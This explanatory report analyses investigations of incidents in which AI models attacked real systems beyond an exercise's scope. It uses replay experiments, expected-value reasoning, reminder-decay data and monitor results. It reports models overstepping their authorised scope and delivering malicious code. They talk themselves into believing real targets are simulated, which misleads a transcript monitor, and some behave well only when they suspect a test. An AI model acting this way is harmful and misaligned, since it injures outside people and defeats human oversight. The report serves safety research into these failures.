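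Mythos 5 also never systematically tested whether the internet was real. In the command example, an agent with p = 0.05 has an expected value of 5 from running the command. If it could first check the machine effortlessly, it would run the command only on test machines, and its expected value would be 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. The check is therefore worth 4.5, nearly as much as running the command without checking. An agent that cares about harm should skip such a check only if it is almost certain of the answer or the check takes a lot of time or effort. The model took hundreds of actions trying to open accounts, so it was not short of time.

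### Evidence that changed its statements

In the most informative experiments, Anthropic edited what the model had just seen at a chosen point in the run and replayed the run from there. At action 67, Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. When Anthropic added signs that the system was real, the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45 percent.

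If the added evidence had raised p from 0.05 to 0.5 in the command example, the agent should have switched from running the command to stopping. An agent that didn't switch might care much less about harm. If it counted harming a real system as a loss of only 15, running the command would be worth 10 − 15p, which is positive until p reaches two-thirds. Another agent might state a probability of 0.5 but act as if it were 0.05, or choose without using any probability.

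But the evidence may also have changed the model's belief less than the jump to 88 percent suggests. That figure counts any remark that the target might be real, even a brief hedge. An agent whose estimate of the probability that the target was real rose from 1 to 8 percent would hedge more often but still be below the 10 percent threshold. At the end of some replays, Anthropic also asked the model directly whether its actions might affect real people or systems. The share of answers that acknowledged this possibility rose only from 10 to 17 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

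AISI's follow-up makes this explanation less plausible. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the malicious code, and added statements suggesting or saying outright that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. From the same edited summary, they either let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it about the maintainer.

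After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After 16 edits, it still continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested seven models this way, and six often attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

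As in the medical tests, the question and the action came from separate continuations, so a model may have formed a different estimate in each. Asking about harm also makes a model think about harm, which it may not do while working. When models attacked, they reasoned about harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 percent of runs, depending on the model. In the other runs, a model could have had an accurate belief available and never used it.

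### Evidence that changed its actions

In replays where Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never went on to publish the package by its original route. In 22 percent of these replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead.

This suggests that the model gave some weight to harm. If it would act when the system has a 50 percent chance of being real, but not when the system is certainly real, then on the example's scale it counts harm to a real system as a loss of between 10 and 20, or at most twice what it gains by finishing the task.

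There may be another reason for stopping, however. A statement that the host is not part of the exercise also suggests that attacking it won't lead to the flag. An agent that cared only about the flag might therefore also have stopped and looked for a simulated route, as Mythos 5 sometimes did. An evaluator could separate these motives by telling the model that the host is real and that attacking it would still win the flag.

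Reminders of the rules worked only briefly. Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, then varied how many turns the model took between the message and the next decision.

| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The chance that a target is real and how bad it would be to harm it don't change much in three turns, so fixed beliefs and values can't explain this decline, which is a failure of choice consistency. Anthropic calls it a momentum effect, meaning that the model keeps doing something because it has already been doing it, and found the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research model incidents.

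The replays may exaggerate the effect. If the turns after the reminder come from the original run, the model reads a history in which it has already ignored the reminder up to three times. It may infer that the rule doesn't apply, or continue the pattern. A model that received the same reminder during a live run would usually stop at its first decision, so it might never produce such a history.

Momentum also can't explain how the attack began. At action 67, the model had not yet committed to the plan, but it still acted outside the test environment in almost half of the replays.

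### Changing the belief to fit the action

When Mythos 5 conceded a small chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56 percent of these cases, the model withdrew the concession and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7 percent.

In one exchange, a Claude model put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent. Asked why it was proceeding, it called that number a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 percent at most, though the question contained no new evidence about the target. Suppose harming a real system has a value of −1,000 and finishing the task has a value of 10. The model should then stop if the chance that the target is real is above 1 percent. At 5 percent, the expected value of proceeding is 10 − 50 = −40, so the model should have stopped. The revised estimate brings the expected value close to zero without any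 change in what the model does.

An evaluator who compared only the model's stated probability with its next action would count this revision as an improvement, because the two now match more closely. Motivated reasoning can therefore raise a model's consistency score by making its beliefs less accurate.

Other results suggest that something besides the evidence influenced the model's answers. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of ordinary follow-up answers, and in 27 percent when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read. It acknowledged harm slightly less often just after a dangerous action than after a harmless one (13 percent versus 17 percent), but the difference is too small to mean much.

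Järviniemi and colleagues examined the arguments models gave for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the software project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by the testers. A human who uses such assistants would have the same file, so it should not have changed the probability that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model, including less capable ones, so lack of ability does not explain the errors.

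All of the invalid arguments favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as a sign of motivated reasoning, since honest mistakes should sometimes point the other way. But the pattern has other possible explanations. The maintainer was real, so a model arguing that the maintainer was real had good evidence to cite and less need of bad arguments. A bias toward whatever the model already believed would also push every error in one direction. A better test would use a simulated target and a task that the model may continue only if the target is real. If the bad arguments then favored "real", the wish to finish the task would be the likely cause.

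Anthropic also looked for hidden doubts using tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Among 234 actions for which Mythos 5's reasoning called the environment simulated, the translation indicated a real one in 44, or 19 percent. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the translations can contain fabricated content. Running the tools on cases where a model's reasoning correctly identifies a simulation would show how often they wrongly indicate a real environment.

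### A model that knew its target was real

Opus 4.7 understood its situation more accurately than Mythos 5 but still attacked. When asked whether its target was a real company, it said yes 89 percent of the time. Its important false belief was about permission. It said 75 percent of the time that it had authorization, apparently because the company shared a name with the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise network.

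Replays support this reading. The table shows how often the model engaged with the company's system after Anthropic added different cues.

| Added cue | Only read pages or data | Tried to change data, bypass controls or scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
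| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.7's actions changed a lot with evidence about permission but hardly at all with more evidence that the company was real, as we would expect from a model that already thought it was real. Its actions therefore depended on at least one of its beliefs, although it may have treated the operator's note as a command rather than as information.

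To apply the threshold here, we take p to be the chance that the company had nothing to do with the exercise. When Anthropic asked the model to divide its probability among several descriptions of the target, it gave this one 25 percent on average. The expected value of attacking is then 10 − 25 = −15, so the model should have stopped. In another exchange, it gave a 95 percent chance that it had authorization. If p is the remaining 5 percent, the expected value is 10 − 5 = 5, so it should have continued. The same attack can therefore look inconsistent with the model's beliefs or reasonable given them, depending on how an investigator phrases the question.

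Opus 4.7 also never asked who had authorized it. When Anthropic asked, the model conceded every time that its authorization did not cover a real company's live system. A pointed question can prompt a concession regardless of what the model believed earlier, but the model could have asked itself the same question. In replays, it questioned ownership or permission only 1.5 percent of the time.

### A model that stopped

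In July, the internal research model seemed the most reassuring of the three. After its target shut down, it spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was in a complete replica of the internet. Later it recognized the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped. Anthropic suggested that more advanced models might be responding better, but warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents.

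The replays showed how much this depended on luck. Anthropic started each replay from the moment of recognition and let the model take up to ten more actions, and it backed off in only 5.5 percent of them. In the other replays, it might still have stopped later. If each set of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, it would have had a 43 percent chance of stopping within 100 actions. But if whatever kept it going through the first ten actions persisted, it might have continued indefinitely.

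The model's actions depended strongly on the statements in its reasoning. When Anthropic began that reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, the model backed off every time. It never backed off when the opening statement was that the environment was simulated, and it backed off 14 percent of the time after a neutral opening. So this model acted on its belief once it had put the belief into words, but it rarely reached the right belief from the evidence. A model may also continue from words placed in its reasoning without believing them, so the 100 percent rate probably overstates the effect of a belief the model forms itself.

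The research model was less biased than Mythos 5 in reading evidence, though the comparison covers only the period when it was actively investigating. During that period, it called 31 percent of what it saw a sign of a real system, compared with 66 percent for a separate copy that saw each item alone. When Anthropic replayed the investigation, the model wrongly concluded 75 percent of the time that it was in a simulation.

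The model's reasoning may have been biased partly because it had no acceptable way to quit. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, the model gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Without that option, it could keep working without admitting to harm only by deciding that the outside systems were simulated.

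### Which explanation fits

A simple false belief does not explain Mythos 5's behavior, since the model attacked even when it answered that real people would suffer. Simple indifference to harm does not easily explain the replays in which one clear sentence stopped the original attack, unless the model stopped because the attack no longer seemed useful. Neither explanation predicts that a reminder would lose half its effect within two turns.

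The results are better explained if Mythos 5 rarely considered its beliefs about harm once it had a plan, and gave harm little weight when it did. Certainty or a new instruction could interrupt the plan, but evidence alone usually could not. It is still unclear what the model actually believed. It may have suspected that the internet was real and said otherwise, or it may have had no settled belief and given whichever answer its recent context favored. The private notes and internal signals slightly favor the first possibility, while the changes after each summary favor the second. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

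Varying the severity of the harm would help separate these explanations. If Mythos 5 became more careful when the possible victim was a hospital instead of a security company, at the same stated probability, it was weighing harm. If it was equally careful in both cases, either it gave harm almost no weight or its choices didn't depend on the calculation.

Most of these figures come from replays of single runs, in which language models imitated the outside systems and classified the results. The replays start after the model has already been working for some time, often badly. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any absolute rate, and says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript and given METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, access to transcripts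 and staff for an investigation of at least eight weeks.

### Newer models and a possible cause

Both organizations built simulated versions of these situations to see whether the behavior was unusual. In Anthropic's exercises, which a model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent and Opus 5 in 31 percent. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Opus 5 in 1 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent. Anthropic's rates are higher partly because it counted more kinds of action and used an automated tester that tried to provoke misconduct.

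In Anthropic's version, every model that did serious harm said its surroundings were fake in some way. This time the models were right, so the test cannot show whether they had good reason to believe this or believed it because it was convenient.

The improvement in newer Claude models is similarly hard to interpret. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2 percent of AISI's runs, while the newer models did so much more often. An agent that correctly believes someone is testing its conduct has a reason to behave well even if it cares no more about harm than Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues are therefore not confident that better alignment explains the improvement.

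Anthropic did not find a single cause for the biased reasoning. One possible cause is that many of its training tasks take place in simulations. A model that assumes it is in a simulation is right during those tasks, so nothing in them contradicts the assumption, as with the self-confirming beliefs described earlier. But Mythos 5 used this excuse less often as training went on, which suggests that training did not reward the excuse directly.

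Anthropic is more confident about a set of training tasks that it built but did not use for the final version of Mythos 5. The tasks were impossible to complete legitimately and rewarded the model for accepting failure. Anthropic left them out partly because it feared they would make the model lazy, and now calls this a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the final Mythos 5 averaged 4.1 and a version trained on more tasks of this kind averaged 2.8.

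Biased reasoning can also mislead monitors for misconduct. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads transcripts after a run and flags dangerous behavior, flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning convinced it that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the messages, actions and results, it flagged about 50 percent. Like the July report, the monitor had mistakenly accepted the model's account of what was happening.

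Anthropic now asks testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If a claim turns out to be false, the model has to decide what that means for its task, and a biased model will conclude that it may continue. An instruction applies whether the internet is real or simulated. But an instruction may not be enough, since Mythos 5 often ignored a reminder that was three turns old. Before the incidents, Anthropic relied largely on the setup of the test environment to contain its models. It has since added software that blocks attempts to leave the environment, ends the task and alerts a person.
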